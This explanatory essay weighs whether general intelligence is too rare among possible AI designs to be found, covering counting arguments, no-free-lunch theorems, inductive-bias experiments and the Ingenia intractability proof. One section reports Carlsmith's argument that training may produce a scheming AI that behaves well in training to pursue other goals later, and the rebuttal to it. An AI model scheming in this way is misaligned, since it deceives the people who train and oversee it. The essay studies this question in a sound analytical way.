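# Is general intelligence too hard to find among possible AI designs, and will dangerous systems come first?

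## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to do most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever build such a machine. Some doubt it because, of the great many AI systems people could build, perhaps only a few would be generally intelligent. Engineers have to find one of those few by trying designs and seeing which do better, and the designs that look promising may not lead to general intelligence. Some people add that harmful systems may arrive first, because a system can do great harm without being generally intelligent.

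Set out as premises, the doubt runs as follows:

1. The number of possible AI designs is vast.
2. Designs with general intelligence make up a tiny part of that number.
3. The signals that guide the search, such as test scores, often favour designs that lead away from general intelligence.
4. Some flawed designs pass for generally intelligent ones.
5. So the search is unlikely to find general intelligence.

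The second claim is shorter:

6. Dangerous designs are more numerous than general ones, or easier to reach.
7. So a dangerous system will come first.

No single author defends all seven lines of the argument. It combines claims from several people, some of whom reject its conclusion. It depends heavily on the claim about misleading signals, because a small target in a large space is hard to find only if nothing points towards it. The second claim needs separate support, because if general designs are hard to reach, dangerous ones might be even harder.

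### The vocabulary of search

A *design space* is the set of all possible designs for something. For bread, it contains every recipe a baker could follow, with every possible quantity of flour, water, salt, sugar and raising agent. For AI, it contains every system that people could build. One can count these systems as programs, as architectures (ways of wiring up a neural network) or as settings of a network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A baker who wants a better loaf *searches* the space of recipes by baking one recipe, tasting the result and using what they learn to choose the next. Evolution, the training of a neural network and human research are all searches in this sense.

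Suppose the baker's family gives each loaf a mark out of ten. If we treat each recipe's mark as a height, the recipes form a *search landscape* with hills and valleys. The baker starts from soda bread, changes one quantity at a time and keeps every change that raises the mark. After some weeks, the recipe reaches a *local optimum*, where it scores higher than all its neighbours but lower than some recipes further away. Sourdough may be one of those better recipes, but it needs a starter, a paste of flour and water that ferments for days. The starter tastes foul on its own, so a baker who kept only what tasted good would throw it out. It is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate design that leads to a better one whether or not it scores well itself.

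A landscape is *deceptive* when making changes that raise the score leads away from the best designs. If the family likes sweet things, each extra spoonful of sugar raises the score a little, and the baker ends up with a passable cake that scores seven instead of a sugarless sourdough that would have scored ten.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who work on evolutionary methods in computing, are the main source of this worry. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, credit them with showing that a search for novelty is more successful than a search for an objective. That is too strong as a general claim, since pursuing the objective works best on a landscape with one smooth hill. Whether it holds for AI depends on what the landscape of AI designs looks like. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller frame this in terms of a local optimum, asking "whether the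 hill we are climbing so rapidly is the right hill."

Here, "deceptive" describes a landscape's scores and where they lead, and does not imply lying. AI safety researchers also use the word in a different sense, to describe the behavior of a system that misleads the people who train or use it.

### The space of possible minds

The first premise has its roots in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), by the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. According to *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018), this space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and the whole range of AI that people might build. Sloman wanted researchers to compare different kinds of mind instead of dividing the world into things with minds and things without. He was not trying to show that any of these minds would be hard to find,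 but he did think that the space has many discontinuities, which matters for anyone who hopes to cross it in small steps.

In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) treats a mind as a program that shows intelligence once it has a real or virtual body to act through. Every program is a string of binary digits, and every such string represents a whole number, so minds are a subset of the whole numbers. To prove that there are infinitely many, he takes a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to N+1. Repeating this step produces an endless series of distinct minds.

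The proof works if one accepts that a difference of a single fact makes a new mind. But the same method, starting from a generally intelligent mind, yields infinitely many generally intelligent minds. We therefore can't infer how rare general intelligence is among possible minds from the fact that there are infinitely many of them.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes the space of possible minds finite by considering only those that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. That leaves roughly two to the trillionth power minds, a number about 300 billion digits long, and all of humanity fits into a tiny dot on his map of them. He urges caution about generalizing, because a claim that all minds do something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind does it has as many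 chances to be true. This argument is a poor basis for sweeping claims that most possible AIs are dangerous, or that hardly any are general.

The tiny dot shows that *human* minds are a small part of the whole, but this does not support the second premise, because there may be many ways to be generally intelligent without being much like a human. Ziesche and Yampolskiy go further and conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, on the grounds that a human mind can run only a limited number of cognitive algorithms. This seems to directly contradict the premise.

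The conflict arises partly because the two claims count different things. Ziesche and Yampolskiy count minds, which are by definition programs that already show some intelligence. The premise counts every system that people could build, including all the programs that do nothing of interest. General designs could therefore be common among minds and still be a tiny fraction of all programs. The word "majority" also has no clear meaning for an infinite collection until someone decides how much weight each member gets. The premise is plausible for programs as a whole, but none of these works measures the fraction that are general.

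Yampolskiy also describes a way to list every mind by going through the whole numbers in order, testing whether each one encodes a mind, and keeping those that do. But Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can correctly decide such questions about behaviour for every program. He avoids this problem by putting a time limit on the test, which means that some of its answers will be wrong.

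Engineers face a more modest form of the same difficulty, because they judge a system by a limited number of tests, and it can pass them all and still lack the ability they were meant to detect. The fourth premise rests on this possibility. Its most forceful advocates are the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues. Their 2024 paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, uses the word "decoys" for systems that seem to have human-like cognition but lack it. They argue that any AI system people create in the short run will be a decoy at best. A system can be a decoy without lying to anyone, if people draw the wrong conclusion from what it does well.

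### Impossible, improbable and late

A person who says that the search will not find general intelligence might mean that it is *impossible* for a machine, so there is nothing to find. They might mean that it is *improbable*, because suitable designs exist but a search with a given amount of time and computing power would most likely miss them. Or they might mean that it will come *late*, because the search will succeed but take centuries. Yampolskiy's list of minds shows why the amount of time and computing power matters. The procedure would reach every mind if it had unlimited time, but it would get nowhere near the trillion-bit designs in the time that anyone actually has.

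Few of the researchers whose work contributes to this argument claim that general intelligence is impossible to find. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher interested in searches that keep producing new things, thinks evolution shows that it can be found. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) calls evolution "a remarkably unintelligent algorithm" that still produced the human mind, using an enormous amount of computation.

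Clune finds the design space daunting but does not conclude that the search will fail. He lists dozens of components that a general AI might need, from memory to planning, and adds that nobody knows how many others remain to be invented. Researchers would then have to combine them, and a component that works well with some may work badly with others. This makes local optima likely, since changing one part may help only after several others change too. Clune proposes to automate the search with an algorithm that learns its own architectures, learning rules and training environments. He thinks this route is somewhat more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, though he is very unsure.

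In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the forum writer Squark defends improbability more firmly, treating the design of an AGI as an optimisation problem. Given a measure that rates every program by its intelligence, the task is to find a program with a high rating. Squark conjectures that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the length of the program. If so, the problem is *intractable*, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with the problem's size that no efficient method solves every case. On this view, evolution succeeded by extraordinary luck, and people observe the success only because there would be no observers without it.

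Squark assigns this conjecture a significant probability but doesn't claim to have proved it. One commenter pointed out that a problem can be intractable in general and still be easy at every size that matters in practice. Squark agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if the conjecture is true. The conjecture may still hold, but this concession removes most of its practical use to an engineer.

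Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable even under ideal conditions. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that their proof concerns arbitrary data and not the structured data that people produce. Van Rooij and colleagues say that human-like AI is possible in principle, that the engineering task is "provably infeasible", and that a system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. The second claim is about the resources required, and the third is a forecast for a specific period. Their main target is the belief that AGI is inevitable and near, and one can refute that belief without showing that AGI is out of reach.

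The second claim requires much less than any of this. It requires only that general intelligence arrive later than the first dangerous system.

### General, narrow and dangerous

A *narrow* system is competent in one domain, such as chess or the design of molecules. A *general* system can do most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who plays chess, works out why the opponent has left the room in anger, and later uses the episode in a novel. A *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, falls between the two. People can use it for many kinds of task, whether or not it counts as AGI.

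Some researchers define general intelligence more strictly than others. Clune means AI that is roughly as smart as humans or smarter, and does not define it further. Van Rooij and colleagues require the ability to apply any belief to any new problem, and their proof concerns behaviour that resembles human behaviour. The stricter the definition, the fewer designs meet it. A proof about human-like behaviour also would not automatically cover a machine that did most intellectual work in an unhuman way.

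A *dangerous* system is one that can cause large-scale harm or substantially help people cause it. This definition does not depend on breadth, so systems described by any of the other terms can also be dangerous. For example, a narrow system might be dangerous because it designs toxic molecules. A general system might be harmless, since most people are generally intelligent and few of them could cause a catastrophe if they tried.

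This overlap can make the second claim trivial. If every general system is dangerous, there are at least as many dangerous designs as general ones, and the first dangerous system cannot arrive after the first general one. The claim is therefore informative only when it concerns dangerous systems that are *not* general.

Yampolskiy's later work is a leading source for the claim in that form. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) writes that AI software that falls short of human intelligence is already hazardous in a number of narrow domains, and he names privacy, discrimination, automated crime and armed conflict. These hazards differ in severity, since a biased hiring program is far less dangerous than an autonomous weapon. He adds that an infinite number of pathways lead to a dangerous AI, which is no doubt true, but an infinite number also lead to a harmless one. His stronger point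 is that some people may build a dangerous AI on purpose, because a search aimed at dangerous systems doesn't have to find one by chance.

Yampolskiy also reports an objection from Alexander Kruel, who argues that developers select AI systems for doing what people want rather than drawing them at random from the space of possible minds. Yampolskiy replies that they select poorly, citing the state of ordinary software. Kruel's objection applies to any *counting argument*, which infers the chance that a real design will have some property from the share of possible designs that have it. If this inference fails for danger because engineers do not draw at random, it also fails for general intelligence, and the rarity of general designs alone does not make success unlikely.

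Yampolskiy does not accept the first claim either. He thinks AGI will probably arrive before the severe effects of climate change, and in 2021 he saw no sign that the leading systems had reached their limits. Squark offers more support for joining the two claims. A commenter asked why the case for intractability would not apply equally to chess programs and image recognition, which engineers had already built. Squark replied that it does not apply to narrow AI, because a narrow system is not a "magic wand" that solves every problem. If that is right, the difficulty applies only to general systems, though it remains open how hard the *dangerous* narrow ones are to build. Squark's own fear was instead that an authoritarian government would reverse-engineer the human brain, improve on it, and use the resulting superhumans to rule the world.

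## Does a vast number of possible designs make general intelligence unlikely to be found?

The number of possible AI designs is enormous. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers every program that would fit in one terabyte of memory, roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive. A terabyte holds eight trillion binary digits, each 0 or 1, so there are about 7 × 10^2408239965311 such programs. Harris expects nearly all of them to crash or get stuck in a loop. Of the tiny fraction that would do anything, only a minuscule fraction would be AI systems capable of designing their own successors. He nevertheless expects many of these systems to exist, because a tiny fraction of such a vast number can still be vast.

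A larger space is more likely to contain suitable designs, but we can't infer from its size how hard they are to find. If one program in a million is good, someone drawing programs blindly will need a million draws on average, whether there are a billion programs or as many as Harris counts. Giving every program an extra binary digit that had no effect would double the number of programs, but the share of good ones would stay the same, and so would the difficulty of finding one.

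The chance that a blind search finds general intelligence depends on the share of designs that have it, not on the total number of designs. In any other search, it also matters how the search moves from one design to the next. Harris models AI development as a one-way walk in which each AI proposes successors and people decide which of them get computing power. A design's *fitness* is the amount of computing power it receives. Average fitness can fall towards zero in this model. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, fitness approaches the highest value that the walk can reach. Neither result depends on the total number of programs, which Harris allows to be infinite.

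### A lock with 28 dials

A lock with 28 dials, each of which can show any of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and a blank), can spell 27^28 different strings, or about 1.2 × 10^40. Suppose only one of them opens the lock. A machine that tried a billion strings every second would need about 4 × 10^23 years to try them all, which is tens of trillions of times the age of the universe.

Now suppose each dial clicks when it shows the right symbol. A thief can turn the first dial until it clicks, which takes at most 27 tries, and then move on to the second. Opening the whole lock takes at most 28 × 27 = 756 tries, even though the number of possible strings hasn't changed.

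This works because the thief gets information before the lock opens, and gets it about each dial separately. The right symbol for one dial does not depend on what the other dials show. To see how much this matters, suppose that the dials click only when a whole group of them is right:

| Dials that must be right together | Number of groups | Most tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 756 |
| 2 | 14 | 10,206 |
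| 4 | 7 | 3.7 million |
| 7 | 4 | 42 billion |
| 14 | 2 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| 28 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^40 |

The locks in all the rows have the same number of possible strings. Opening one ranges from an afternoon's work for the thief to a hopeless task, depending on how many parts have to be right at once.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges finds the same neglect of partial progress in creationist arguments against evolution. Creationists calculate the chance that a working protein would assemble itself all at once, getting figures such as one in 10^77. But a new protein usually starts from an old one. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% similar, so one can fairly easily evolve from the other, though either would be very unlikely to arise from scratch.

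The lock is unrealistic because its dials can click at the right symbols only if its maker already knew the combination. Nobody knows the design of a general intelligence, so developers have to rely on signals of partial success, such as a system's errors on examples. These signals may be missing or misleading.

Developers do get a great deal of feedback when they train a neural network. The usual method is *gradient descent*. A computer measures the network's error on the training data, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Holly Elmore's *AI is found, not designed* describes this as a search through a space of settings far too big to test one by one. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and campaigns for a pause in AI development, adds that the method relies on the error changing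 smoothly as the weights change.

In the lock analogy, every dial gives a weak signal at every step. The signal covers only small changes and depends on the current positions of all the other dials. Clune worries that one component of a general AI may help only after several others have changed, which would be like a lock with large groups of dials that must be turned together. Nobody knows how large those groups are for general intelligence, and knowing the number of possible programs doesn't help us find out.

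### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready showed that any two search algorithms perform equally well when their performance is averaged over all possible problems. These "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation seem to rule out any successful search, because they imply that a clever search is on average no better than a blind one.

For example, suppose that a baker has three recipes, A, B and C, and that each loaf either passes or fails. There are eight possible landscapes, from the one where all three pass to the one where all three fail. If the baker tries A and it passes, four landscapes remain. B passes in two of them and fails in the other two, as does C. The baker has therefore learned nothing from A's success about which recipe to try next, and no rule for choosing it is better than any other.

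The same reasoning works for any number of recipes. For every landscape where an untried recipe does well, there is another where it does badly but every recipe tried so far does just as well as on the first. The theorem gives the two landscapes equal weight, so they cancel out.

In real kitchens, a search method's gains and losses don't cancel out. An extra gram of salt barely changes a loaf, so a baker who has made a good one has reason to try similar recipes. Most of the landscapes that Wolpert and Macready average over have no such pattern, and an extra gram of salt is as likely as any other change to turn the best loaf into the worst. Gyges argues more generally that the problems people want to solve are not random and that most of them resemble other problems.

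We can also give simpler landscapes more weight in the average. Gyges cites work by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt in which a landscape's weight halves with each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. The no-free-lunch result fails under this weighting, so some algorithms do better than others on average. This doesn't show that a search for general intelligence will succeed, since an algorithm can beat blind drawing and still get nowhere near its target. But the theorem gives no reason to expect failure unless the landscape of AI designs has no useful pattern, and that claim needs a separate argument.

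### Counting arguments about danger

People who worry about dangerous AI have argued over the same kind of inference. Kruel objects to it by claiming that each new generation of AI has to be better than its rivals at understanding what people mean and doing it, or it will not get through research and on to the market.

Yampolskiy's reply that developers select poorly is reasonable, but we still can't infer the chance of getting a bad design from the share of possible designs that are bad. He also describes an optimistic version of that inference, in which strictly malevolent minds are only a small subset of possible minds, so humanity may get a harmless one by luck. He rejects this as a gamble, and it is also a bad argument for the reason Kruel gives.

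The most developed counting argument about danger concerns *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while a non-scheming AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. In the strong version of his argument, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. He prefers a weaker version, in which there are enough ways to end up with a schemer that we should take the possibility seriously.

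In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope (2024) reply with a parody of Carlsmith's argument. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to get new examples right, because an overfitting network can do almost anything outside its training data. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

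Belrose and Pope work this out for a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments are correct on all 992, and the share of these that are also correct on more than half of the other problems was too small for their software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this task do learn to add numbers they have not seen.

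In this example, only a minute fraction of the possible assignments produce correct addition, yet gradient descent finds one. Rarity of this kind is therefore not enough to make a search fail, so it can't by itself show that general intelligence is too hard to find. Addition is much simpler than general intelligence, and every training problem came with its correct answer. These differences in task and feedback may well matter, but we can't infer them from the size of the space.

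Ordinary training finds solutions that work on new data, even though networks can also represent solutions that don't. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing *badly* on a set of held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Many of them also had weights close to those of networks that ordinary training produces.

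Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possible outcomes the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the line's two endpoints at random, the chance is one in three. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the chance is one in two. If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is one in four.

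We could count AI designs as programs, settings of a network's weights, or patterns of behaviour, and there is no reason to expect the same share to be generally intelligent each time. A "random" design has no definite meaning until someone says how the search picks designs.

### Can a better count rescue the argument?

Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay reply that it refutes only a careless way of counting. A careful count would cover programs or weight settings, and simple rules would then make up far more of the total. In a program of 100 binary digits, a rule that needs only 20 digits leaves the other 80 free to take any values, so 2^80 programs follow that rule. A rule that needs 90 digits leaves only 10 free, so 1,024 programs follow it. Addition is a simple rule, while most ways of overfitting are long lists of arbitrary answers, so this count correctly predicts that networks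 will learn to add.

The reply is good, but it changes the argument. Another commenter asks what counting designs still adds if we weight them by simplicity. The conclusion now depends on whether the design we want is simple compared with the alternatives, and we cannot learn that from the total number of designs.

Simple rules are also not always the ones that developers want. The same commenter describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. The researchers fixed this by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes. Astronomically many bizarre rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the AI learned a simple rule both times, and the training data determined whether it was the one the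 researchers wanted.

Some people think that developers will find general intelligence even though it is rare, but that safe goals are too rare to find. Others think the reverse. Anyone who rejects uniform counting in one case has to explain why it is acceptable in the other.

People who worry about goals have one fairly good explanation for treating goals differently from abilities. Training scores a system on what it does. A system that lacks an ability will fail tests of that ability, so training can weed it out. But a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its real goal is, so, as one commenter argues, the scores do not separate good goals from bad ones. The count then covers only the designs that score equally well, which is much easier to defend than a count of every possible design.

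But if the scores fail to separate general systems from systems that merely do well on the tests, the same argument applies to general intelligence. In either case, we can't tell from the count which of the equally good designs the search will pick. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with legs. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce one with legs, yet it isn't that hard to set up a selection process that favours legs. The author accepts that counts provide some evidence, but thinks they deserve less weight the further they are from how developers actually train these systems.

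### Picking among designs that fit the data

A learning method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to favour some designs over others that fit the evidence equally well. Researchers disagree about where the bias of neural networks comes from. Gradient descent may steer towards good solutions. Alternatively, the architecture may ensure that most of the weight settings that fit the training data are good ones, so that almost any method of finding a fit would work.

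Researchers can test this by removing gradient descent. In a procedure called Guess and Check, they choose all of a network's weights at random, repeat until a network gets every training example right, and then test that network on new examples. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks found by random sampling did well on new examples. This suggested that gradient descent might not be needed to explain why networks generalize, although Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that the tasks were very simple.

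Teney, Nicolicioiu, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the source of the effect. They could still reproduce it after changing the formula that measures a network's error, but not after replacing the standard architecture with one they had built to have no bias. Their explanation is that random weights in a standard network nearly always produce a simple function, and a simple function that fits the training data tends to be right about new data too. Random sampling is therefore unlikely to find the bad solutions, although they exist.

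Later experiments were less favourable to random sampling. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tested Guess and Check on tasks with two possible answers and found that networks trained by gradient descent did better on new examples. They used at most 32 training examples because the method quickly becomes impractical with more. A random function has a 1 in 2^n chance of getting n two-way answers right, which is about one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. A network's bias can improve those odds, but the number of guesses needed still rises quickly with the amount of data. Yang and colleagues, however, used a different technique and much more data, and found that typical networks that fitted the data often did as well as carefully trained ones.

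Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied small image-recognition networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, and so 2^75,958 possible settings. That is far too many for Guess and Check, so they estimated how many settings gave each level of accuracy. Their program moved through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, favoring levels of accuracy it had visited less often. From these estimates, they could work out how well a network chosen at random from those that got every training image right would do on new images.

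With 30 training images of handwritten digits, such a network in the smallest design would typically recognise 28.5% of new digits, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap between random sampling and gradient descent was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all six combinations of network and image set, though it did not shrink with every increase in the number of images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent supplies most of the useful bias when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. They caution that their networks are small and differ from ordinary ones, whose weights can take many values.

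The 75.0% figure is evidence against treating every way of labelling the new images as equally likely. If all labellings were equally likely, a network that fitted the training data would get about 10% of the new digits right, since there are ten digits to choose from. Weight settings picked without regard to quality do far better, because many different settings produce the same simple function.

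Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, have now proved a result of this kind for networks of any depth whose weights can take any value within a fixed range. They consider a learner that picks at random from all the weight settings that fit the data, which they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule. Suppose that a small network, with width w and depth d, could explain the data. The learner uses a larger network, with width W and depth D, and sees n examples. With high probability, its error rate on new examples is then at most about

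w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the width of the large network therefore roughly doubles the bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

The proof works by comparing volumes in the space of weights. A small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, because many of the large network's weights can vary without much changing what it does. These near-copies take up far more of the space than the settings that fit the training data but fail on new examples. So the large number of possible settings is part of the reason a random setting that fits the training data is likely to work on new examples, even though that number was supposed to make good designs hard to find.

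The search method matters as well as the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky, Ran-Milo and Cohen, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model that theorists use to study neural networks. It proves that Guess and Check gets worse as the model gets wider and that it performs worse than gradient descent. Madhow and Wang also accept that nobody could feasibly run their learner. In practice, a search still needs good feedback to reach a setting that fits the data at all.

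Their result also depends on two conditions that may not hold for general intelligence. One is that a small network can explain the data, but nobody knows how small a network could be and still do most intellectual tasks. The other is that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. A generally intelligent system must also handle unfamiliar tasks, and a low error rate on examples from the same source does not guarantee that it will.

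## Has anyone proved that learning cannot produce human-level intelligence?

Nobody has proved that learning cannot produce human-level intelligence, although van Rooij and colleagues say they have. Madhow and Wang assumed a network that fits its data. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that, for human behaviour, nobody can find such a network in a reasonable time. Their proof concerns a learner that must handle data from any source. Human behaviour is only one source, and the proof does not show that it is one of the hard ones.

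### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia has examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

They call Ingenia's task *AI-by-Learning*. Given a number K and a way to draw examples from a distribution D, Ingenia has to find a program of length K or less for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), this algorithm must satisfy

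Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a situation, described by a string of n binary digits. A larger n allows for more complicated situations.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours. Each is a string of m binary digits, so their number, |B|, is 2^m.
- B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s, and |B_s| is their number.
- D determines how often each situation comes up and what people do in it.
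- A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s, and Pr is the probability over situations drawn from D.
- K is the amount of memory available for the program.
- ε(n) and δ(n) are margins that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Such margins are called *non-negligible*.

The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is one that a person might show. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and a person might show eight of them in any given situation. A random pick would then look human 0.78% of the time. If n is 100 and both margins are 1/n², Ingenia needs an algorithm that looks human 0.79% of the time, and the learning method has to produce one in only 1 of 10,000 attempts.

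Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low on purpose, because a proof that nobody can meet it would also apply to every more ambitious goal. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable algorithm exists. Their proof still holds if every candidate algorithm runs quickly, because the difficulty is in finding a good one.

### The proof

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a puzzle called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. In this puzzle, a source produces pairs, each consisting of a string of n binary digits and one extra digit. The solver also gets a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

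- In the *perfect* case, some efficient program of length k or less always predicts the extra digit from the string.
- In the *chance* case, no program of length k or less predicts it with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to say which case holds. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, a program in the chance case can beat a coin toss by at most 1/2^100, or about 8 × 10^-31. Perfect prediction is far better than this, but a solver who has not found a good program can't tell whether one exists.

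The argument then runs as follows:

1. Assume that someone has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its data to the method, as if the strings were situations and the extra digits were human behaviour. Set K equal to k.
3. Test the algorithm that the method returns on fresh examples, and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the algorithm with the best score.
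5. If that algorithm does noticeably better than a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run of the method has a probability of at least δ(n) of finding a program that beats chance. If that probability is one in 10,000, 50,000 runs produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. In the chance case, no program of the permitted length does noticeably better than a coin toss, so the method cannot return one that does. The procedure therefore nearly always gives the right answer, and it is fast if the method is fast.

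But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the *Ingenia Theorem*. They take the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, in which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Because both Hirahara's proof and the five steps above use randomness, the theorem must assume that some problems in NP have no fast method even for a computer that can make random choices and is allowed rare mistakes. This assumption (written NP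 ⊄ BPP) is slightly stronger than the better-known P ≠ NP. As Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, computer scientists widely believe both, but nobody has proved either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that every system engineers build must go wrong in exponentially many situations, because engineers can only run feasible procedures or cut short unfeasible ones. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language, perception and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because anyone who could quickly build and join the pieces would have a fast method for building the whole. This last step is valid if the theorem applies to human minds.

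### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

In step 2 of the proof, the learning method receives data unrelated to people. A method that learns well from human behaviour could fail on these data, and the proof would then be invalid. Similarly, the existence of unbreakable ciphers doesn't show that children can't learn their parents' language.

The main objection in Guerzhoy (2024), *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, is that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol D for two different things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer could produce quickly. If D is human behaviour, they have not shown that a fast learner could solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If D can be any such distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that some functions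 are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data and a free choice of methods make the task easier, but having to learn from every possible source makes it much harder. The bound therefore does not apply to an engineer who needs to learn from only one source.

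A very simple function can still defeat a particular learner. For example, a lamp might be connected to 30 switches and turn on whenever an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on. The learner sees the switches in many random positions, along with whether the lamp is on, and has to work out which switches belong to the group. There are about a billion possible groups. Every wrong guess predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, even if it is wrong about only one switch, so the learner gets no sign that it is getting closer.

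The forum post *The subset parity learning problem* describes a game of this kind, in which one player commits to a network and a way of training it, and the other then picks the secret group. Training by gradient descent does badly at this game when there are many switches. But each observation of the lamp is also an equation about which switches belong to the group, so a program that solves simultaneous equations can find the group from little more than 30 observations. How hard it is to learn the group from the same data therefore depends on the learning method.

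The difference lies in the learners' inductive bias. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose architecture suits photographs because it treats nearby parts of an image as related. He thinks any repaired proof would have to address the possibility that some learner has a bias that suits human behaviour. Nobody knows of such a bias, and he accepts that nobody may ever find one, but no theorem rules it out. Van Rooij herself has qualified the result in a way that leaves room for such a bias. According to a 2024 report on one of her talks, published in the online Dutch studies journal Neerlandistiek, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

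A repaired proof would also need a precise definition of human-like behaviour. Ingenia's problem refers to B_s, the set of things people might do in each situation, but nobody can write that set down. Guerzhoy notes that much of this behaviour is highly structured. Nearly all human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess, so we can dismiss most distributions of moves before seeing any data. Without a definition, mathematicians can't show that human behaviour contains a known hard problem.

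Someone could reply that human behaviour is so varied it must include the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues give this reply some support by noting that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If people follow arbitrary procedures and the data record only the starting point and the result, some of those results will be impossible to predict.

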